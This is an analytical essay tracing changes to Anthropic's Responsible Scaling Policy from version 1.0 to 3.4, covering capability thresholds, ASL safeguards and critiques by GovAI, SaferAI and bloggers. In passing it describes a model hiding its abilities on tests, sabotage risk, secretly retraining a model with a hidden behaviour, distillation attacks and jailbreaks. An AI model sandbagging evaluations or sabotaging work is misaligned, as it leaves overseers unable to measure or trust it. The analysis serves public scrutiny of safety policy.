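Autonomous replication is a model's ability to acquire money and computing power, run copies of itself and avoid being shut down. In version 1.0, early signs of it were enough for ASL-3. Anthropic would test a model on tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, and the model reached ASL-3 if it passed at least half. The five sample tasks included writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines and secretly retraining an open model to insult anyone who asks about its birthday.

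The scoring made the trigger sensitive. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, so even a model that succeeds on only one try in fifteen would pass about half the time. But with only five tasks, the result also depended heavily on chance. A model that can pass 60% of all such tasks would still have a 32% chance of passing two or fewer of the five and missing the trigger.

In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint. When a model can do a wide range of software engineering tasks of the same length, Anthropic tests it further and "aim[s]" to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to meeting it, by then. The standard becomes mandatory only once a model can replace a junior researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress. A model with those abilities could presumably do most of the shorter tasks too, so the new trigger covers fewer models than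 the old one. In its early thoughts on ASL-4, Anthropic had listed autonomous AI research as a possible sign of that level.

Anthropic explained that it had chosen the replication trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threat, and that it now believed abilities at this level did not require ASL-3. The changelog did not include the analysis behind that conclusion.

The misuse trigger also became narrower. Under version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe in any field, and red-teaming had to include cybersecurity. Under version 2.0, only help with CBRN weapons counted. Anthropic put destructive cyber attacks on a list of abilities to investigate, without a threshold, partly because the same skills might be useful for defence. A model that excelled at such attacks but could not help with CBRN weapons would therefore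 no longer have qualified for ASL-3. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* raises the possibility that the new wording also leaves out moderately sophisticated attackers, since it refers to people with basic technical backgrounds.

Version 2.0 also made the misuse trigger stricter in one respect. Anthropic had allowed a model to drop from ASL-3 if dangerous information became more widely available. Under version 2.0, it compares the model's help with the online resources of 2023, so later leaks onto the internet no longer make a model look less dangerous. Removing cyber attacks loosened the trigger, however, and seems the larger change.

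### The promise removed from ASL-2

In a distillation attack, someone sends a model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers, roughly copying the first model's abilities without stealing its weights. Under ASL-2, Anthropic had committed to monitoring for this and other large-scale abuse that extracts details of a model. It deleted that commitment in version 2.0 but kept most of the surrounding security list almost word for word, so the deletion is the clearest weakening in the update.

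Anthropic argued that models under ASL-2 had not reached harmful capability thresholds, so copying their abilities would not be very dangerous. It added that distillation remained a concern for more capable models. But the levels were cumulative, so ASL-3 had inherited its monitoring promise from ASL-2, and Anthropic did not write a new one into the ASL-3 standard. The company may have kept monitoring anyway, if only to protect its business.

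At the same time, it strengthened ASL-2's deployment requirements by adding a bug bounty that rewards people who report universal jailbreaks. The changes to ASL-2 were therefore mixed.

### New rules for testing

Under the older rules, if a model passed a test that Anthropic had set in advance, the company had to activate the next level's containment measures, or pause training if those measures were not ready. It could avoid this if it found that the test was too conservative, but it then had to write new tests and update the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming training.

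In version 2.0, Anthropic instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was safely below each threshold, so a model might need stronger safeguards without having passed any particular test. But the company also chooses the tests as it goes along, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case succeeds. Anthropic said that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

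Anthropic also removed two numbers. The first was how much further work evaluators had to allow for when testing what a model could do. Under the old rule, a model counted as ASL-3 if it could do something dangerous after further work costing less than 1% of its training cost. That is $100,000 for a model that cost $10 million to train and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion. Under the new rule, evaluators have to match what realistic attackers could do. If attackers could spend $1 million, the new rule is stricter for the cheaper model and laxer for the more expensive one.

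The other number was the safety buffer. Anthropic had to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better training methods. Its tests were supposed to trigger while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Suppose a test triggers at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6. A model just below 1 unit at one test will have grown to at most 4 units by the next, which is still below 6. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced this buffer with informal forecasts because the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer it needed. The result of the weakening test is unclear for this change, because nobody could reliably tell which model tests had met the old requirement.

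Anthropic extended the interval between assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Six months was not a firm limit, because a full assessment followed only if a "routine" preliminary check showed that it was due. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* gives the example of a check at 5.5 months, too early to require an assessment, followed by one at 7.5 months, when the assessment is already late. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update read the rule as a commitment to assess models at least every six months.

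### The shortfalls Anthropic disclosed

When Anthropic published the new policy, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the old one. Each involved a testing rule that it relaxed or replaced in the same update.

Anthropic had run some evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, which the new policy extended. It had also replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the old policy, and the new one no longer prescribed any tasks. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, including letting it reason step by step and taking the best of several answers, and Anthropic replaced the old instructions on drawing out abilities. In one field, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, which the new policy dropped.

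Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disputes Anthropic's claim that the tests were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the models, because techniques were missing. The Anthropic employee conceded that the underestimate had been significant, but said the models were so far below the thresholds that better techniques would probably not have changed the result. The post's author agreed that the result would probably have been the same.

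Anthropic resolved these lapses largely by changing the rules to fit what it had done. The deadline it missed by three days may well have been a bad one, and nobody outside would have known about most of the lapses if the company had kept quiet. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. The announcement mentions the first three shortfalls but not the missing buffer, which is described on the linked page. In the press, Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks* (2024) describes the update as "a more flexible approach".

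### Reports, reviews and a wider exception

Anthropic's largest additions in version 2.0 were procedural. For each major decision, it now had to write either a Capability Report, arguing that a model was far enough below a threshold, or a Safeguards Report. Internal teams would criticise the reports, outside experts would contribute to the assessments, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would receive the reports before deployment. Anthropic also promised to publish summaries, to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year.

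These additions make the policy harder to ignore and leave a record of why the company made each decision, but they do less to stop a bad decision. The yearly review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures and explicitly excludes whether the outcomes were safe. The same two officers still make the decisions, with advice from outside experts.

Anthropic also widened the exception that let it loosen its own rules. Version 1.0 allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Version 2.0 replaced that exception with the clause on competitors, which does not require an emergency on that scale or prior consultation with a government.

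### SaferAI's rating and the forum debate

About two weeks before the update, the French nonprofit SaferAI published its first ratings of how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic came first of six companies with 2.2 out of 5, a "moderate" score, according to a TIME report excerpted in prorevnews' *Artificial intelligence* (2024). A member of SaferAI then criticised version 2.0 as weaker and vaguer than its predecessor. In a later round, Anthropic came first again with 35%, which SaferAI classed as "weak". If the two scales are comparable, this was a fall from 44%. The fall is poor evidence about version 2.0, because SaferAI's methods or Anthropic's other practices may also have changed.

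The discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* is more useful because the author went through SaferAI's charge part by part. The author agreed that the autonomy threshold was much higher and the deployment standard somewhat weaker, but did not think the security standard had become weaker, and said both versions of it seemed quite vague. The author also agreed that the policy as a whole was vaguer, but doubted that the old one had ever contained precise thresholds and measures.

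Another participant thought the new security standard was notably *less* vague on the most important points, because it specified which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it would validate its defences. The author was persuaded, since nobody yet knew which defences would work best and a promise to build particular ones might waste effort. The author also withdrew an accusation that Anthropic had misdescribed the old autonomy threshold as only a warning line, after another reader showed that the original text was ambiguous.

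The author still objected that such general promises need independent checking. A less careful developer could adopt version 2.0 and approve whatever it liked. One reply defending Anthropic called third-party audits a "fabricated option", since no organisation could currently carry them out. A METR employee disagreed. METR had limited staff and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice, but the employee thought developers' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle, especially for lighter checks such as reviewing a company's evaluation plans or placing an observer inside it.

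## 2025 to 2026: ASL-4 stays unspecified and ASL-3 becomes a name for existing protections

When Anthropic revised ASL-2 and ASL-3 in October 2024, both levels already had written requirements, but ASL-4 had little more than a name and a promise to define it. Anthropic withdrew that promise in March 2025, kept referring to ASL-4 safeguards for another eleven months without writing them, and then dropped the level. It kept ASL-3, but since February 2026 it has used the name for the protections it already has rather than for a standard they must meet.

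### The promise of 2023

Anthropic worded the promise in several ways in RSP 1.0. Most generally, it committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Elsewhere, it promised more specifically that before first training an ASL-3 model, it would describe the capabilities that make a model ASL-4 and write "warning sign" evaluations for them, meaning tests that trigger a little before a model becomes dangerous. The deadline came when a model in training triggered the ASL-3 tests, and Anthropic could not train that model further until the ASL-4 tests existed.

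The order matters because a model can keep improving after it triggers the first set of tests, and a company that kept training it without tests for the next level might not notice if it reached that level too. Anthropic expected the ASL-4 tests to be hard to write because a misaligned model might recognise a test and hide its abilities, and because it is difficult to predict what many models could do together.

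The detailed versions of the promise did not cover ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic had to define and implement those only when a model came close to ASL-4, and then had to pause training until it had done so. The general version may have promised more, because Anthropic also wrote that "ASL-N" primarily meant a set of safety measures, and in that sense defining ASL-4 includes defining its safeguards. But Anthropic probably intended the narrower promise, because it repeated that one in three places.

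### The withdrawal in March 2025

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1. It explained in the changelog that keeping the promise would add unnecessary complexity, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." Instead, whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds, add any that would need more than the new safeguards, and check that the model was far enough below them.

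The observation about grouping is correct. A model might help with biological weapons long before it can replace a researcher, or the other way round, so "the first ASL-3 model" doesn't set a clear deadline for every kind of danger. But Anthropic could have kept a separate promise for each kind, since the same version added CBRN-4 above CBRN-3 and split the AI research threshold into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. For example, it could have promised to write the tests for CBRN-4 before it trained a model that reached CBRN-3. The grouping problem is a reason to reword the promise, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic stopped committing to write the tests in advance.

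Version 2.1 still required Anthropic to design and run tests that gave strong evidence that a model lacked the skills relevant to the higher thresholds, but Anthropic could design them while it was deciding whether to release the model. Under the 2023 promise, the tests would have existed before Anthropic trained the model any further, so its later results could not have influenced which tests were chosen.

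By the weakening test, the change is mixed. A developer that describes ASL-4 capabilities can pass version 2.1 without writing tests for them in advance, which version 1.0 required, but it must now also reconsider its other thresholds.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic called version 2.1 "minor updates". The page mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the withdrawal of the old commitment. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 fifty-two days after version 2.1 took effect. The old commitment may already have come due by then, depending on when the model first triggered the need for ASL-3, a date Anthropic has not disclosed.

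### Obsolete's article and Anthropic's reply

The gap attracted attention on the day of the release. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model although its policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how ASLs worked. After the article was published, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered warning-sign tests, and that these were still missing.

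The October 2024 revision is a poor explanation because changing what "ASL" meant did not cancel a promise to write tests, and Anthropic's own changelog lists the withdrawal under March 2025. The later reply was better, since CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 were in the policy. Obsolete also slightly misdescribed the promise as one not to *release* an ASL-3 model until Anthropic had figured out what ASL-4 meant. The detailed promise covered less but came due earlier, during training.

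Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its update page, but not on the page itself. A reader added that Anthropic had replaced the old commitment with a new one, which the article should have mentioned.

The spokesperson also disputed that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing the roles of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete doubted the strength of this check. TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors, though this doesn't show how many of them the Trust had appointed. A stronger objection is that rules about who approves a change don't determine how clearly Anthropic announces it.

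### Ruling out a standard that nobody had written

Obsolete quotes Anthropic's announcement that it had "ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needs the ASL-4 Standard." RSP 2.2 tied ASL-4 to two capability thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5. Anthropic could therefore rule out the standard by showing that the model was far enough below both, without first specifying the safeguards ASL-4 would require.

Anthropic had written very little about what ASL-4 required. For CBRN-4, it expected to require the ASL-4 deployment and security standards and planned to explain them in a future update. For AI R&D-5, it required "at minimum" ASL-4 security, which it described only as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. It had to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and in any case before it trained or deployed a model that reached that threshold.

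The lack of a written ASL-4 standard would have mattered if Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the thresholds for it. Anthropic had to treat doubt as a crossing, so it would have had to write the standard and build the protections before going ahead. The people judging the model's capabilities would have known that an unfavourable result might delay the model for an unknown time. GovAI lists this incentive among the justifications for the later rewrite, because Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold if doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The incentive doesn't show that the decision on Claude Opus 4 was wrong, but it makes the tests behind that decision more important, and Anthropic no longer had to fix those tests in advance.

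On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold below ASL-4 defined as the ability to do a junior researcher's whole job. But it said that this threshold was also becoming increasingly difficult to rule out confidently, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk of the model committing sabotage. Two weeks later, version 3.0 took effect without the AI R&D-4 threshold.

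### Arguments in place of levels

In version 3.0, Anthropic lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold. The first is its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do. The second is its recommendations for the whole industry, which it thinks would keep catastrophic risks reliably low. Anthropic intends to promote these recommendations through its example, research and lobbying, but does not commit to following them if other companies don't.

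The recommendations are organized around arguments a developer should be able to make, rather than safety levels. For instance, if a model can help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in great detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. In 2023 it had promised to write such evaluations one level ahead.

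Anthropic conceded that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but until they do, it judges its own.

Anthropic also dropped the rule that a model counts as crossing a threshold if Anthropic cannot rule it out. Under version 3.0, a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research when Anthropic *determines* that the model could compress two years of past progress into one. This weakens the trigger in a field where Anthropic had just said that thresholds were becoming harder to rule out.

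### What "ASL-3" now refers to

The name ASL-3 still appears in two rows of the new table. In a one-paragraph appendix, Anthropic writes that it still uses the levels for "present levels of risk mitigations", meaning the ones it maintains for existing models, and cites its first Risk Report as an example. For future capabilities, it considers a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which actors the argument should address.

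Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic had to show that its protections met ASL-3. Now "ASL-3" is a name for the protections Anthropic already has, so it no longer makes much sense to ask whether they satisfy ASL-3. There also can't be an ASL-4 until Anthropic has built a stronger set of protections and decided to call it that.

The objection to rigid lists fits RSP 1.0 much better than the versions in between, so it doesn't fully explain why Anthropic gave up the levels. Anthropic had replaced most of the ASL-3 lists with required outcomes in October 2024, for much the same reason. By version 2.2, meeting the ASL-3 security standard largely meant making a case that the company was protected against certain attackers, which is close to what Anthropic now says it prefers.

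For models that can help with known weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) at least as robust as its first ones, access controls for trusted users exempt from the classifiers, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic may change the details as long as the measures remain at least as robust. The words "ASL-3 protections" link to the May 2025 announcement describing the measures, not to the standard they were meant to meet.

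The new promise is weaker than the old standard in one way and possibly stronger in another. If criminals develop better techniques, protections as good as those of 2025 may no longer keep them out. Anthropic would then fail version 2.2 but could still say that it had maintained its ASL-3 protections. The new promise may be stronger because some of the protections Anthropic had built exceeded the old standard's requirements. For example, two-party control over access to model weights also constrains the engineers whom the standard no longer covered. If Anthropic removed that control without an equally strong replacement, it would arguably break the new promise even if the old standard allowed the removal.

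It is unclear how binding the promise is. Anthropic writes in a footnote that the column containing its own plans summarises commitments made elsewhere and doesn't indicate "any separate or additional plans". The closest commitment elsewhere in the policy is weaker. When a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic will either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes, and it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The footnote also refers to related documents, such as the Frontier Safety Roadmap, but Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments". GovAI nevertheless counts maintaining ASL-3 protections among Anthropic's explicitly unilateral commitments, and the words "we will maintain" support that reading.

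The new meaning also makes ASL-3 less useful to other companies. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic wanted its approach to be "exportable", so that others could adopt it and regulators could learn from it. Anthropic's existing protections are harder for another developer to adopt than a standard that specifies which attackers it must stop, because the policy describes the security protections in only half a sentence.

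Anthropic left the ASL-3 plan and the appendix unchanged in version 3.4, in July 2026. It now classifies a model's abilities by thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2, as in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. By version 3.4 it had also renamed one threshold, from "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", without changing the definition, whereas it had kept the name ASL-3 but changed what it meant.

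### Version 2.2 and version 3.0 row by row

The table pairs each threshold in RSP 2.2 with its closest successor in RSP 3.0.

| What the model can do | Required in RSP 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in RSP 3.0 | Recommendation to the industry in RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Strong argument about individuals and small teams; precautions against opportunistic theft |
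| Help expert teams develop weapons | ASL-4 deployment and security expected, details unwritten | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more uses; advice to policymakers | Protection even against well-resourced attackers; roughly RAND SL4 |
| Do a junior researcher's whole job | ASL-3 security; written case about misaligned goals | No such threshold; Risk Reports cover sabotage | Strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage |
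| Dramatically accelerate AI research | At least ASL-4 security; written case expected | Security research, central logs, alignment tests, outside review | Roughly RAND SL4; protection against the most privileged insiders; strong argument about dangerous goals |

The first threshold became narrower. CBRN-3 included radiological and nuclear weapons, while its successor covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. GovAI notes that Anthropic didn't explain why it removed the other two kinds, and suggests that Anthropic may now think they are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

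Anthropic calls its industry recommendations "ambitious", but its own plan is more demanding in the first row. It recommends that the industry guard against theft with the kind of precautions that stop opportunists, such as central control over software updates. Under RSP 2.2, ASL-2 security had to stop most opportunistic attackers, but a model with these abilities needed ASL-3. A developer with roughly the old ASL-2 security could therefore plausibly follow the recommendation. It would still have to argue that small teams couldn't cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, but the recommendation doesn't mention organised cybercriminals or corporate spies, both of which ASL-3 explicitly covered.

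This fits Anthropic's argument from May 2025 that attackers are more likely to gain such a model's abilities through a jailbreak than through theft. But it leaves the company's stronger security with little support in its own policy. If Anthropic wanted to relax ASL-3 security for these models, it could cite its own view of what the whole industry needs.

In the second row, Anthropic's plan falls well short of its recommendation. For models that can help expert teams with novel weapons, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, and will advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Security that would stop even well-resourced attackers appears only as a recommendation. A company with exactly ASL-3 protection would have fallen short of what Anthropic expected to require in version 2.2, but it can carry out the plan in version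 3.0. The change is a weakening, with the reservation that Anthropic had only "expected" to require ASL-4 here. (It reworded this threshold in May 2026 and kept the plan.)

The recommendations also describe ASL-4 safeguards in far more detail than Anthropic ever had before, though by then it had stopped planning to require them of itself. Anthropic now writes that well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak an ASL-4 model reliably, or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen or modified copy.

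AI R&D-4 has no direct successor. Its security requirement had lost most of its practical effect because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security, but the written case about misaligned goals had yet to be produced. Anthropic no longer commits to producing one. It will still describe its models' capabilities and tendencies in Risk Reports, and it expects to be able to make the recommended argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage. The new sabotage threshold may apply earlier than the old one, since it requires only moderate autonomy in a system that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets.

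The last row covers everyone in the company, including the engineers whom Anthropic excluded from ASL-3 in May 2025. Anthropic recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access shouldn't get significant help in causing a catastrophe. That would require controls on the most privileged technical staff and on the chief executive, who is also one of the two people who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports. In version 2.1, Anthropic had committed to strengthening its insider protections in preparation for ASL-4. Its own plan now is to keep comprehensive logs of critical development work and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Logs can reveal a theft and may deter one, but they don't by themselves stop an engineer from copying the weights.

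The other plans in that row are mostly projects and reports. One is to carry out "moonshot" research projects into unusually strong security. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had met its Roadmap goal of launching these projects and replaced it with harder, more detailed goals. The quick success mainly shows that the original goal was modest, and is weaker evidence about the state of Anthropic's security.

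### The collective-action argument

Anthropic separates plans from recommendations mainly because it sees the risk to society as depending on every developer. If one company paused to build safeguards while the others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

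A careful developer's pause raises the total risk only if the other developers' risk grows by more than the pause removes. Suppose the careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and two careless ones add 4 points each, for a total of about 9. If the careful developer pauses, its point disappears, but the others may each add more because they no longer benefit from its research or feel pressure to match its standards. The total rises to 9.2 if they each add 4.6 points, but falls to 8.4 if they each add only 4.2.

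The argument therefore depends on how much a leading developer's presence makes other developers safer, which Anthropic does not estimate. A pause might even make them safer. GovAI suggests that a pause would credibly signal that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, and could prompt the joint action Anthropic wants.

Anthropic gives more specific reasons in its announcement. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. This uncertainty makes it harder to persuade governments, which Anthropic thinks have moved slowly and now prioritize competitiveness and growth. It also expects the safeguards for higher levels to be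 very hard or impossible for one company to achieve.

As evidence for that last point, Anthropic cites RAND's statement that SL5 security, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". But the security Anthropic moved into its recommendations is roughly SL4. RAND's statement is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic could reach SL4, or something between its present security and SL4, at an acceptable cost.

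Anthropic also makes its old policy sound stricter than it was. The policy had included a clause on competitors since version 2.0, but Anthropic writes in the introduction to version 3.0 that it had committed to acceptable risk levels "without regard to" what other developers did. Because of that clause, Anthropic did not need a new policy to escape the collective-action problem.

Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would "undermine the intended spirit of the RSP." Readers would then have seen it reach ASL-4 without the protection they had reason to expect, so dropping the name was the more honest choice. Anthropic also explained that it had intentionally left the later levels "largely undefined" until it knew more, but it didn't mention that it had once promised to define part of ASL-4 by a deadline.

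### GovAI's assessment

GovAI published an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who gave their own views, not the organisation's. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they became more positive after studying it. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment but relied on the competitor clause, and would then have been tempted to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. Williams and Freund prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that Anthropic won't fulfil.

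They also point out that Anthropic hasn't lowered any existing safeguard and has weakened only its commitments to stronger ones in future. This is a reasonable description of practice in February 2026. Their most useful observation about the future is that Anthropic reversed its starting point. It used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

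The starting point matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delaying highly capable models when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong safety case. Neither commitment applies if one rival is close behind and publishes little about its safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic's safeguards would have stayed in force in that case unless it decided to use the competitor clause. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to the company.

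Williams and Freund welcome the Risk Reports, partly because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They also welcome a new commitment to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable. But they doubt that a report admitting a high risk would draw as much attention as a pause would, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must get outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a very capable model.

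GovAI also lists commitments that Anthropic could have made alone without giving up much, such as minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Anthropic therefore had more choice than the three options imply. For novel weapons, it could have promised security between ASL-3 and RAND SL4 and specified what that would include. The collective-action argument explains why a company might refuse to wait for SL4, but not why its minimum for much more dangerous models should be the security it had already built for less dangerous ones.

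## May 2026: a weapons threshold is reworded shortly before a model launch

Three months after it rewrote the RSP, Anthropic changed its threshold for when a model counts as able to help develop novel chemical or biological weapons. The new threshold took effect on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of the policy. Two days later Anthropic published the system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.8. On 9 June it released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with extra safeguards, while a few trusted partners received Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed.

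In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its CB-2 threshold. It also wrote that the model, without its safeguards, can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Until 26 May, the threshold was the ability to "significantly help threat actors".

### The wording before and after

The old text comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) keeps it. The table compares it with the text in version 3.4. That version's changelog lists no further change to this threshold after version 3.3.

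| | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 | Effect on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Little change |
| How much help | Significant | Enough to replace one of a small number (such as hundreds) of world-leading specialists | Weaker |
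| Which work | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole path from design to deployment | Weaker |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Stronger |
| Baseline | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 | Stronger or unchanged |

Suppose a model lets a team of good biologists work five times as fast but cannot do the work of the specialist they lack. If the weapon is destructive enough, the model meets the old threshold but not the new one. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, meets only the new threshold. The weakening test therefore gives a mixed result.

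The weaker part probably matters more in practice, because a model will likely become useful to experts before it can replace them. But the 2023 baseline is an improvement, because without it Anthropic could have argued that a dangerous model adds little when rival models already offer the same help.

### Anthropic's reason and the objection to it

Anthropic's only explanation for the revision was that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". It did not say what was wrong with the old one. Plausibly, the problem was that any model good at science will significantly help a team of experts, so the old threshold would eventually have covered models that were just ordinary research assistants. If only a few hundred people have the skills to develop such a weapon, and almost none of them would work for terrorists, a model that replaces those people is much more worrying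 than one that speeds up everyone else.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this threat model in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), his review of that model's system card. He accepted that the lack of a top virologist may be one barrier, but thought that many smaller barriers together also protect the world. A well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. He also doubted that the danger becomes serious only when a team can manage the whole process with the model's help.

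This disagreement depends on how hard the specialist's part is compared with the rest. Suppose a weapons project has four independent stages, each with a 30% chance of success. The whole project then has a 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, chance of success. A model that raises every stage to 50% without replacing anybody raises the project's chance to about 6.3%, nearly eight times as much. A model that replaces the specialist and makes one stage certain raises it to only 2.7%. The new threshold would probably cover only the second model, although the first is more dangerous. But if the specialist's stage had a 1% chance of success, replacing the specialist would make the project 100 times as likely to succeed, and the new threshold would cover the right model. Anthropic's policy describes scarce expertise as "currently the primary barrier" but gives no evidence for this.

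Mowshowitz called the new threshold strictly harder to pass and therefore a weakening. "Strictly" is too strong, since Anthropic also lowered the required scale of harm. He could see why somemight choose the new threshold, but he objected more to how Anthropic presented it. Anthropic described the change as a revision in the policy itself, but as a clarification in the system card for Opus 4.8, where he first learned of it. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* (2026), a post on LessWrong, makes the same criticism. Both are right, because no fair reader would have taken "significantly help" to mean "replace a world-leading specialist".

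### The evidence on Mythos 5

Anthropic applied the wording of version 3.3 to Mythos 5 and placed the model "near the border" of the threshold. It considered the strongest single sign of CB-2 abilities to be an exercise in which six biologists with PhDs were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

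Anthropic inferred that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The exercise is too small to show this reliably. If all six pairs were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every pair also used the model, so the exercise does not show that the specialists would have won without it.

Other results also favoured CB-2. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants at predicting the properties of unpublished RNA sequences. In a task on the protein shells of harmless viruses, it kept its accuracy when testers supplied potentially misleading training data, while earlier models got worse. Several of the experts who tested the model for misuse said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

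However, Anthropic found that the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. The model tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. In a trial, five teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios on paper, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic added that AI systems generally do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best out of a model still takes a lot of expertise. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so the most important question, whether they would work, remains unanswered.

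Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise, but might now replace a few. Anthropic expected the model to speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and to "materially increase their chances of success". It rated the resulting catastrophic risk as low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty.

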